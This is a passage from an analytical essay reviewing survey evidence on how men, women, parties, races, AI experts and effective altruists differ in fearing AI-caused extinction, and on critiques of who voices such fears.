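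Party makes at most a modest difference to this kind of worry. YouGov found that 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned that a technology, not necessarily AI, would end the human race. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on a survey from 16 to 18 September, found that most Americans worried that AI would act on its own to harm people, and that their views did not closely follow party or age.

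The most detailed evidence on how men and women judge loss of control comes from a survey by Uğur and Dursun, in which women scored slightly higher than men on a five-point scale of fear of an AI revolt (*d* ≈ 0.12). A randomly chosen woman would be more afraid than a randomly chosen man about 53% of the time, and sex explains less than 0.5% of the variance. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from 0.01 to 0.29 points, equivalent to a *d* between 0.01 and 0.23. Even the top of that range is below the gender gap in general concern about AI in Quinnipiac's American poll of March 2026 (*d* = 0.36).

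There may be no gap between men and women, since the difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Uğur and Dursun compared the sexes on nine scales. Even if the sexes did not differ on any of them, nine independent comparisons would produce at least one result this strong by chance about 31% of the time.

Uğur and Dursun's sample is a further reason for caution. They collected answers in a single country, presumably Turkey, between July and October 2024, using institutional mailing lists, social media, and paper questionnaires in educational and community settings. This convenience sample consists of people who were easy to reach and willing to answer, so it can't show how afraid Turks in general are. It is a better guide to the difference between men and women, as long as frightened women were no more likely to respond than frightened men. But the sample also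 showed no significant gender gap in general AI anxiety, so it can't show whether the gap shrinks when people think about catastrophe.

The scale also mixes fear with belief. One of its three items is "AI may one day act against human control." An engineer who thinks this is possible but isn't worried about it would agree as readily as someone who is terrified.

### How likely people think extinction is

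*Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019), by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, reports a 2018 survey that asked 2,000 Americans what would follow if machines could do almost all economically important tasks better than a typical person. Some 12% expected the result to be extremely bad, possibly human extinction, and another 22% expected it to be bad on balance, while 26% expected it to be good or extremely good. Respondents rated how good or bad the outcome would be, so the results don't show how likely they thought extinction was.

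In April 2023, the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 American adults how much they worried about AI in daily life and, in a separate question, how likely they thought extinction was. The researchers separated the questions because a person who says they are "very concerned" about extinction could mean that it is probable, that it would be terrible, or that they feel anxious about it. They recruited respondents through Prolific, an online panel, and used a statistical model to adjust the answers to match the population by age, sex, race, income, education and party.

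| Answer, April 2023 | All adults | Difference between men and women |
|---|---|---|
| Worry a fair amount or more about AI in daily life | 28% | None described |
| Extinction from AI at least moderately likely within 10 years | 9% | None described |
| Extinction from AI at least moderately likely within 50 years | 22% | None described |
| AI at least moderately likely to become more intelligent than people | 67% | Women more sceptical |
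| AI will do more harm than good | 31% | Women more negative |
| Support a pause on some AI research | 51% | Women more supportive |
| Support regulation by a federal agency | 70% | Women more supportive |

The only difference between groups that Rethink Priorities describes on the chance of extinction is by age, with older people thinking it less likely. The researchers could have missed a small gap between men and women, because a difference of about 3 points could easily be due to chance in a sample of this size. But if women's answers about the next 50 years had been 0.36 standard deviations higher than men's, the same gap as on general concern in Quinnipiac's poll, about 27% of women and 17% of men would have thought extinction at least moderately likely. The researchers are very unlikely to have left out a 10-point gap, since they mentioned a 3-point gap between the parties elsewhere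 in the survey.

There is no good evidence here that women give higher probabilities of extinction than men. Daily worry varied little between groups, so the survey doesn't support the claim that women worry more either. Women did expect less good from AI than men, and they wanted more restraint.

Women's doubts about superhuman AI make the answers on extinction harder to interpret. If extinction would require an AI more intelligent than people, its probability is the product of two others:

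chance of extinction = chance that such an AI exists × chance that it then causes extinction

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the average man sees a 75% chance that superhuman AI will be built and an 8% chance that it would cause a catastrophe if built, while the average woman puts these chances at 60% and 10%. Multiplying the two chances gives 6% for both, so they would give a pollster the same answer even though the woman thinks a superhuman AI would be more dangerous. This calculation is a simplification, since a less intelligent AI might also help someone cause a catastrophe, but it shows why equal estimates need not mean equal views of the danger.

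Whether a question sets a time limit matters at least as much as the respondent's sex. When YouGov asked about extinction from AI without giving a date, 44% called it very or somewhat likely. That was twice the share Rethink Priorities found when it set a limit of 50 years. The two organisations also offered different answer options, which could explain some of the difference.

Newer figures on probability are broken down by vote rather than sex. Public First, a London research firm, surveyed 2,064 American adults online for Politico from 13 to 15 September 2026. Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) gives the results, with people classified as right or left by their 2024 presidential vote.

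| Answer, September 2026 | All | Right | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will almost certainly destroy humanity | 17% | 17% | 17% |
| Significant risk | 20% | 17% | 26% |
| Moderate risk | 26% | 27% | 29% |
| At least a moderate risk (sum of the above) | 63% | 61% | 72% |
| Pause AI development | 48% | 44% | 58% |
| Continue AI development | 31% | 40% | 28% |
| Don't know whether to pause | 22% | 16% | 13% |

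Blaze Media stresses how closely the left and right agree, and they were about equally likely to see doom as nearly certain. But the left was 11 points more likely to see at least a moderate risk, which is equivalent to a *d* of about 0.3. That gap is a little smaller than the gender gap in general concern and far smaller than the partisan gap on climate change, but larger than the partisan gap of less than 2 points in the Wisconsin survey of October 2025.

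The parties may have begun to diverge. Blaze Media notes that Senator Bernie Sanders had just proposed a ban on developing superintelligence and that President Trump had rejected the idea, so voters had a cue from each side. The cues were mixed, because Steve Bannon, a close ally of Trump, had also called for federal action. The difference between the two surveys may instead come from their wording, since one asked about risk to society and the other about the destruction of humanity.

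### Support for a pause and for safety rules

Women favoured a pause on certain AI research more than men did in a 2023 Rethink Priorities survey. Respondents were told that some technology leaders had signed an open letter calling for the pause and that others disagreed. Overall, 51% of adults supported the pause and 25% opposed it. Men were about 1.5 times as likely as women to oppose it, which implies that roughly 30% of men and 20% of women did.

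Women were more likely than men to support a pause, although they were more doubtful that AI would ever surpass people. This may be partly because they expected less good from AI. A pause would delay AI's benefits, and people who expected AI to do more good than harm were especially likely to oppose one. Support was also higher among people who worried more or thought extinction within 50 years more likely.

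In 2023, opinions on the pause did not vary by party, although Democrats favoured a federal regulator more than Republicans did. The researchers suggested that people may have seen the pause as something companies would impose on themselves. By September 2026, the left was 14 points more likely than the right to want a pause. Different pollsters asked different questions, so this isn't a measured trend, but the difference is too large to be explained by chance alone.

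*AI Crosstabs* (2026) reports a June 2026 online poll of 1,007 likely voters by the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), an advocacy group. It gives answers by sex on safety rules for AI, but not on a pause. Several questions mentioned cyberattacks, biological weapons or nuclear attacks, so respondents had large disasters in mind. Each question gave arguments for both sides or described two approaches.

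| Stricter option (and looser option) | Stricter: men | Stricter: women | Looser: men | Looser: women | Not sure: men | Not sure: women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support (oppose) government safety testing | 64% | 55% | 22% | 23% | 14% | 22% |
| Support (oppose) formal safety review | 69% | 61% | 21% | 18% | 10% | 20% |
| Required (voluntary) review | 65% | 64% | 26% | 17% | 9% | 18% |
| Focus on safety review (on AI opportunity) | 66% | 71% | 25% | 14% | 9% | 15% |
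| Formal review (light-touch oversight) | 65% | 71% | 27% | 14% | 8% | 15% |
| Government-led (company-led) standards | 61% | 63% | 30% | 19% | 9% | 18% |

A difference of less than about 8 points between men and women could be due to chance. Women were not consistently more likely than men to choose the stricter option, and on the first two questions they were less likely to. On the other four, they were 9 to 13 points less likely to choose the looser option. They were less sure on every question. A journalist could accurately report from this poll either that women support AI safety testing less than men or that they are half as likely to favour light-touch oversight.

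The first question may have measured trust in the government as well as views on safety. It was about testing that the federal government was already doing with AI companies, and 33% of the women approved of Trump as president, compared with 48% of the men. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to oppose the testing (28% against 18%), but also more likely to prefer a compulsory review to a voluntary one (70% against 62%). Some people may want strict rules but not want this government to do the testing.

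The differences by race do not look like a white male effect, in which white men are the group least concerned about danger, because that should make white voters, if anything, less supportive of safety rules than other voters. In the poll, 70% of white voters supported a formal safety review, compared with 50% of Black voters, and 40% of Black voters preferred company-led standards, compared with 20% of white voters. The poll included only 185 Black voters, but a 20-point difference is still more than chance would usually produce. However, these answers are about policy, and Black voters may consider AI no safer than white voters do but distrust the officials who would run a review. The published figures also don't separate white men from white women.

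How many people want a pause depends heavily on the alternatives a pollster offers. In September 2026, 48% of the Politico sample wanted to pause AI development. Quinnipiac gave people four options, and only 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% chose to slow down. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll that The Straits Times reported, 55% thought slowing down would be a good thing and 13% a bad thing. Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reports an AP-NORC poll in which 64% held that view. These results show that most Americans want slower development, but a person who thinks AI is moving too fast may not want to halt it.

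### The test of messages about AI risk

People can worry about a danger, think it likely and want new rules without acting on their concern. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested which warnings about AI would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their local representative. They surveyed 1,063 Americans online on 20 and 21 October 2025.

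The researchers wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the person picked the most and least compelling. On average, each person saw each message about three times. A message scores well if people often pick it as the most compelling and rarely as the least. This technique, called maximum difference scaling, prevents people from rating everything as very important.

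Of the six message themes, jobs ranked first, children also did well, and existential risk ranked last. The paper's abstract describes existential risk as the weakest theme "across all demographics", but in the detailed results it was worst or second-worst for most groups and fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

Women responded more strongly than average to the messages about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction worked mainly with Trump voters and the oldest respondents. So group differences appeared when the danger was specific, and messages about a catastrophe caused by weapons appealed to a different audience from messages about extinction caused by AI. Hierarchists, who in Douglas's theory fear threats to order and security, might be expected to respond to the weapons messages, but the researchers did not measure worldviews.

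The test measures relative appeal, so it doesn't show that extinction leaves people unmoved. A person who found all 18 messages alarming would still have had to pick a least compelling one each time. The test also used only three messages per theme, so a single message could shift a theme's average. One about an AI therapist lowered the average for mental health, and a better message about extinction might have raised the average for extinction. Two of the four researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to engage the public with AI risk, and the paper recommends campaigning on everyday harms, so an independent repeat would be valuable.

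Trippenbach and colleagues think warnings of extinction fail because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and have no personal experience of anything similar. Their experiment did not test these explanations, but if the explanations are right, they apply to nearly everyone, which would leave less room for differences between groups.

### Why group differences may shrink

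Many people probably have no settled view about whether AI will cause extinction. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a survey of 3,008 registered voters from 29 May to 3 June 2026. In the survey, 27% said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of the voters thought extinction was likely but did not name AI as one of their top two issues.

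Roughly 2% of voters (27% minus 25%) both expected extinction and put AI among their top issues, and roughly 4% put AI among their top issues but did not expect extinction.

| Voters | Share of all voters | Share of this group naming AI as a top issue |
|---|---|---|
| Think extinction from AI is likely | 27% | 2 / 27, or about 7% |
| Do not say it is likely | 73% | 4 / 73, or about 5% |

Voters who believed that AI would end humanity were about as likely as other voters to consider AI important. Some who expected extinction may think it is far off or that politicians can't prevent it. A simpler explanation is that many had never considered the question and gave an answer that sounded reasonable. Rethink Priorities worried about the same kind of "pseudo-opinions" in its own survey.

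Random answers from people with no settled view make differences between groups look smaller. Suppose that among people with a settled view, 27% of women and 17% of men think extinction is at least moderately likely. If half of each sex have no view and answer at random, with 22% of them choosing "moderately likely" or more, the survey will show (27 + 22) / 2 = 24.5% of women and (17 + 22) / 2 = 19.5% of men. The measured gap is then 5 points, compared with 10 points among people with a settled view.

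Kahan expects people with different worldviews to divide over a risk once their groups have taken positions on it. Before 2026, neither party had an obvious position on extinction from AI. If leaders on both sides take up the question, more people will learn what their group thinks, and differences between worldviews that are now hidden because people answer without much thought could appear in surveys.

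Men usually claim to know more about AI than women do, which may also narrow the gender gap in worry about extinction, even if women are still more cautious in other ways. In YouGov's survey of late 2024, 36% of all adults were concerned about AI ending the human race, compared with 49% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI. In the Italian survey by Russo and colleagues, however, people who thought they knew more were less anxious about AI in general. Men's confidence could therefore make them less worried about AI in general but more worried about extinction. Uğur and Dursun found a hint of something similar. The 55 people who had used AI for six years or more feared a revolt more than those who had used it for a year or less, by 0.6 points, but this difference was not significant after their correction either.

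Another possible reason is that extinction would kill men and women alike. This would explain why Rethink Priorities described no gender gap in estimates of extinction, but not why men were more opposed to a pause. People may want a pause for reasons unrelated to extinction, such as fear for their jobs or doubt that AI will benefit them.

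## Who worries among AI experts and AI risk communities

Many of the loudest warnings of AI catastrophe come from circles that are mostly white and male, although on a simple reading of the white male effect, white men should be the group least alarmed by AI. One of these circles is effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers.

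In September 2026, some of the warnings came from inside the AI companies. The Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) describes the resignation of Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon, who said that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic on making AI systems act in line with human values, put the chance that AI will cause human extinction within the next decade at more than 10%.

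Coxon and Hubinger are not typical of men who work on AI, most of whom are optimistic about it.

### Men and women among AI experts

*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), a Pew Research Center report, compares surveys of 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts living in the United States. The experts had written papers for or spoken at one or more of 21 AI conferences. Of the experts who responded, 74% were men and 21% were women. Both surveys took place between August and October 2024.

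| Answer | Male experts | Female experts | Men in the public | Women in the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's impact on the US over 20 years will be positive | 63% | 36% | 22% | 12% |
| AI's impact on the US over 20 years will be negative | 12% | 23% | 32% | 37% |
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 53% | 30% | 15% | 7% |
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 11% | 24% | 46% | 55% |
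| AI is more likely to benefit than harm them personally | 81% | 64% | 31% | 18% |
| They will one day trust AI to make important decisions for them | 58% | 30% | 18% | 9% |

Women were more worried than men in both groups, and the gap was wider among the experts. If answers about AI in daily life are scored −1 for more concerned, 0 for equally concerned and excited, and +1 for more excited, men score about 0.5 standard deviations higher than women among the experts and 0.25 higher among the public. But expertise made more difference than sex. Female experts were about half as likely as men in the public to be more concerned than excited.

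As in Pew's later poll of the public, men and women differed more over AI's benefits than over its harms. Male experts were 27 percentage points more likely than female experts to expect AI to have a positive impact on the country, but only 11 points less likely to expect a negative one. Many of the women who did not expect a positive impact thought the good and bad effects would be equal.

The female experts were more worried than the men about the misuse of personal data, biased decisions and inaccurate information, and about as worried about impersonation and job losses. They were less likely to think that AI designers take women's views into account (27% against 50%) and more likely to want more control over how AI affects their own lives (67% against 54%). These results fit the vulnerability explanation of the white male effect, in which people see more risk in a technology when others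 control it. The results don't fit the idea that women worry because they know less, since nearly all the experts had used a chatbot and 86% had a postgraduate education.

Where experts work may explain some of the gap between men and women in excitement about AI. Among experts at private companies, 54% were excited, compared with 45% at universities. But even if every man worked for a company and every woman for a university, this 9-point difference would explain less than half of the 23-point gap.

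Research field may matter more than gender. Pew drew its list partly from technical conferences and partly from events on fairness, ethics and society. If more of the women came from the latter, the gender gap may reflect a difference between engineers and people whose job is to study what goes wrong. The sample contained only about 210 women, and 12% of the people on Pew's list responded, so the survey is a weak guide to the exact size of the gap among AI experts in general.

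Pew's survey of experts also cannot test for a white male effect. Half the experts were Asian and a third were white, and Pew did not report their answers by race because too few Black and Hispanic experts responded.

### Experts compared with the public

On Pew's broadest question about harm, some 20% of experts thought it extremely or very likely that AI would cause major harm to humans within 20 years, compared with 35% of the public. Among experts, 46% thought such harm unlikely. The two groups were about equally worried about some specific harms. In each, 55% were highly concerned about bias, and 70% of experts and 66% of the public were highly concerned about inaccurate information.

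Other comparisons also suggest that experts differ from the public mainly in how much good they expect. In *Scientists’ Perspectives on the Social Impacts and Regulations of Artificial Intelligence*, Bao (2022) found that American AI scientists saw about as much risk in AI as the public did, but more benefit. In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) asked 119 academic experts and 1,110 members of the public to judge brief scenarios about what AI might do, from creating jobs to regarding humans as a threat. The experts again saw more benefit, but they also saw less risk and thought the developments more likely to happen.

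The experts also gave risk less weight, relative to benefit, when they judged the overall value of a development. This is a difference in values, because two people who agree about the dangers and benefits of a scenario can still disagree about whether it is worth having. Douglas and Kahan would expect scientists, like everyone else, to have such values. But the study gives little information about any single danger, because each expert rated only 15 of the 71 scenarios and an average of about 25 experts rated each one.

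### Researchers' estimates of extinction

The largest surveys of AI researchers come from AI Impacts, a research organisation that has run them since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2024) reports the October 2023 round, in which 2,778 researchers took part. Respondents to one question estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median estimate was 5% and the mean 16.2%.

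AI Impacts published the next round in September 2026, using answers from December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* ("Not only the tech companies' rebels are afraid", 2026), AI Impacts analysed replies from 1,580 researchers. The median answer to the same question had doubled to 10%, while the mean had risen only to 18.3%. In 2023 between 38% and 51% of researchers, depending on how the question was worded, gave a probability of at least 10%. In 2024 the share was 51% across all wordings. Because people tend to answer such questions in round numbers, the median can jump from 5% to 10% when this share rises from just below half to just above it, even if few people have changed their minds.

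These figures combine men and women, so they don't show whether female researchers consider extinction more likely than male researchers do. A substantial minority of this mostly male profession does consider it quite likely, with 26% giving a probability of at least 25%. The estimates also come mainly from men. If women made up a fifth of the sample, as they did in Pew's, and their average estimate were 5 points higher than the men's, including them would raise the overall average by only one point.

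We can't infer the women's estimates from Pew's results either. Female experts in that survey were more worried about bias and the misuse of data, but a researcher can worry about both without expecting AI to escape human control. She may consider extinction unlikely because she thinks AI systems are unreliable and overrated.

Grace and colleagues found that researchers who had thought more about AI risk tended to give it higher probabilities. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts were highly skilled in machine learning but had little exposure to the main ideas of AI safety. Learning the arguments may have made some researchers more worried, but worried people are also more likely to read about a danger, and the surveys can't separate these explanations.

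70% of AI researchers surveyed in 2023 thought society should give AI safety research a higher priority, and 54% said that getting advanced AI to do what people really want was a very important problem or among the most important in the field. But they did not generally think it was more valuable to work on than other problems in AI.

Grace and colleagues cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how researchers asked the question. With wording effects that large, a gap of a few percentage points between men's and women's estimates would be hard to interpret.

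### Who joins and who speaks

The people who warn about AI in public are a small and self-selected part of the field. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* ("There is a chance of human extinction, says a former researcher at big AI labs") describes video interviews that the non-profit Palisade Research held with 12 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving put the chance of human extinction at about half, and Neel Nanda put it at 10% or more. Palisade concedes that the sample isn't representative. It approached people through its own contacts, those with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview, and members of safety teams are overrepresented.

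Nanda's minimum of 10% matches the median in the latest survey of researchers. Hubinger's figure is also close to it, but his was for extinction within ten years, while the survey question had no deadline and also covered permanent disempowerment. His estimate is therefore much more alarming than it looks beside the survey result.

How a survey's respondents are selected can affect estimates of AI risk much more than their sex does. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of people who attended an event on the subject at Harvard University. Their median estimate of the probability of catastrophe before the event was between 40% and 60%, compared with 5% among AI researchers surveyed in 2023. Slight differences in wording and advances in AI since 2023 may explain part of the gap. But the attendees had also chosen to come to an event about extinction,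 so they were not representative of Harvard, let alone of the public.

The best evidence on sex differences within a community that worries about AI comes from effective altruism. In *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization*, Pedersen and Moss analysed how about 1,850 people in or close to the movement ranked the causes it might spend money on. About 70% considered AI risk a top or near-top priority, and about 70% said the same of global health and poverty, compared with 35% for climate change.

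Among Effective Altruism community members surveyed, women and non-binary respondents gave higher priority than men to climate change and mental health. *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*, a summary by Rethink Priorities, adds global poverty to that list. Neither source names AI risk as a cause on which the sexes clearly differed. Men were marginally more inclined to give money to "longtermist" causes, those that matter most for the distant future, which in this survey included global catastrophes. So men in the movement seem to rate the danger from AI slightly higher than women do, if there is a difference at all. AI could still rank lower among women's priorities because they rate other causes higher.

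Involvement in the movement mattered much more. Highly engaged respondents would give 38.9% of the movement's resources to longtermist causes, compared with 29.7% among the less engaged, and they also rated AI risk higher. Pedersen and Moss compared equally engaged men and women, which could hide part of a gender difference. If men were more likely than women to become highly engaged, and highly engaged people are more concerned about AI, men would be more concerned on average even if equally engaged men and women agreed.

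In earlier rounds of the survey, being a man predicted a preference for longtermist causes over others, but highly engaged men and women supported longtermist causes equally. This may be because women who care more about climate change or poverty leave as the movement turns towards AI, so the women who stay have priorities similar to those of the men who stay. Or long involvement may persuade men and women of the same arguments. To tell which explanation is right, researchers would need to follow newcomers over several years and survey those who leave as well as those who stay.

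Selection into a movement can reverse a gender gap in worry that exists in the public. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 15% of women and 10% of men are seriously worried about AI catastrophe. If a movement recruits some people because they fear AI, mainly through programming circles where men are more numerous, and others because they care about poverty, the men in it could be more likely to worry about AI than the women.

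| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| People in the public | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Worried about AI catastrophe | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Worried people who join | 100 (10%) | 45 (3%) |
| People who are not worried | 9,000 | 8,500 |
| Unworried people who join | 90 (1%) | 85 (1%) |
| Members who are worried | 100 of 190, or 53% | 45 of 130, or 35% |

Women worry about AI more than men do among the general public, but less than men do within the AI risk movement. The pattern reverses because of who joins the movement, not because anyone changes their mind. Most women who fear AI don't attend the movement's meetings, so a visitor would wrongly conclude that the fear is a male trait.

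The same comparison would be useful for readers of the forum LessWrong and the blog Astral Codex Ten, which have both discussed AI catastrophe for years. But for the same reason, a gap among their readers would be weak evidence about men and women in general.

### The argument from who is worried

Some critics think that fear of extinction reflects the social position of those who feel it. The scholar Kate Crawford made an early version of this argument in her 2016 New York Times essay *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem*. She wrote that the loudest voices on the dangers of superintelligence were those of affluent white men, and suggested that for them the greatest threat might be a machine that could prey on them. People who already faced discrimination had more immediate problems with AI, such as software that was more likely to wrongly label Black defendants than white ones as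 future reoffenders.

Crawford's argument is strongest as a claim about attention, where it resembles Douglas's account of how groups choose which dangers to focus on. Effective altruists fit that account. Their movement has limited money, and its women and non-binary members would give more priority to climate change and mental health. A movement with more women would probably spend somewhat differently, though how engaged members are affects their priorities more than their sex does.

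The claim is weaker as an account of who fears extinction. Surveys of the public have found little or no difference between men and women, and Rethink Priorities described none by race or income. Stephany and Duszynski offer a similar hint from Britain, where women made up 55.5% of the 965 people who named terrorism as a risk of AI. That is only slightly above women's share of the population, but it doesn't suggest that large-scale dangers are mainly a male concern.

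Pew's survey of the public also doesn't support the idea that white people worry less about AI in general. Some 54% of white adults were more concerned than excited, compared with 47% of Black adults, 47% of Hispanic adults and 28% of English-speaking Asian adults. White Americans are older on average, and older people were more concerned, so age may account for some of this difference.

These surveys only partly address Crawford's argument, which was about the people who set the agenda. Women may consider extinction as likely as men do when a pollster asks, yet never raise the subject themselves. Extinction messages drew a weak response in the test by Trippenbach and his colleagues, so Crawford may be right that ordinary people have other priorities, but that applies to most men as well.

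Critics can also go further and argue that fear of AI is unfounded because privileged men hold it. This doesn't follow. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that a danger is real, and then hears a group warn of it. How much the warning should change their mind depends on how likely the group would be to give it if the danger were real and if it were not. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence:

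new chance = (0.1 × *R*) / (0.1 × *R* + 0.9 × *N*)

Here *R* is the chance of a warning if the danger is real and *N* is the chance of a warning if it is not.

| How the group behaves | *R* | *N* | New chance that the danger is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warns mainly when there is a danger | 80% | 20% | 31% |
| Often warns when there is none | 80% | 40% | 18% |
| Warns whatever the facts | 80% | 80% | 10% |

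If privileged men would warn of superintelligence whether or not it was dangerous, their warning isn't evidence either way, and an estimated 10% chance of danger stays at 10%. The warning would lower that estimate only if the group were more likely to raise the alarm when there was no danger than when there was. Showing that a group has a motive for its belief therefore removes the group's testimony as evidence, but any other evidence remains, including the arguments its members give and how AI systems behave in tests.

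The same reasoning applies to people who dismiss the danger. One Black expert told Pew that "mainly straight White men or men of color" were investing in AI and excited about it. In Pew's survey, 60% of experts at universities had little or no confidence that companies would develop AI responsibly, compared with 39% of experts at companies, who have more to lose from distrust. Research on the white male effect was largely an attempt to explain why some white men underrate technological danger. A critic who uses a man's position to discount his worry, but not his lack of worry, has assumed the conclusion.

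Sceptics suspect that employees of AI companies talk about extinction because it makes their product sound powerful. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told Palisade's interviewers that people were right to be suspicious of her, because an AI lab pays her. But a researcher whose career depends on AI also has a reason to play down the danger, and it isn't obvious which motive is stronger.

Most people can't assess the arguments on most subjects, so who believes something still matters to them. The useful evidence for them is agreement among people with different interests and backgrounds. The AI Impacts surveys provide this better than the interviews with laboratory staff, because they cover thousands of researchers who had not come forward to warn about AI. But only a tenth of those invited to the latest survey responded, and AI Impacts thinks it underrepresents researchers at the leading companies,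 who now publish less.

Researchers could adapt Kahan's vaccine experiment to measure how much the speaker's identity affects the dispute. They could give people the same argument for or against worrying about extinction and attribute it at random to a man or a woman, white or Black, who works for an AI company or a civil rights group. If Crawford's critics and supporters are both responding to the argument itself, changing the speaker's name and photograph should make little difference.
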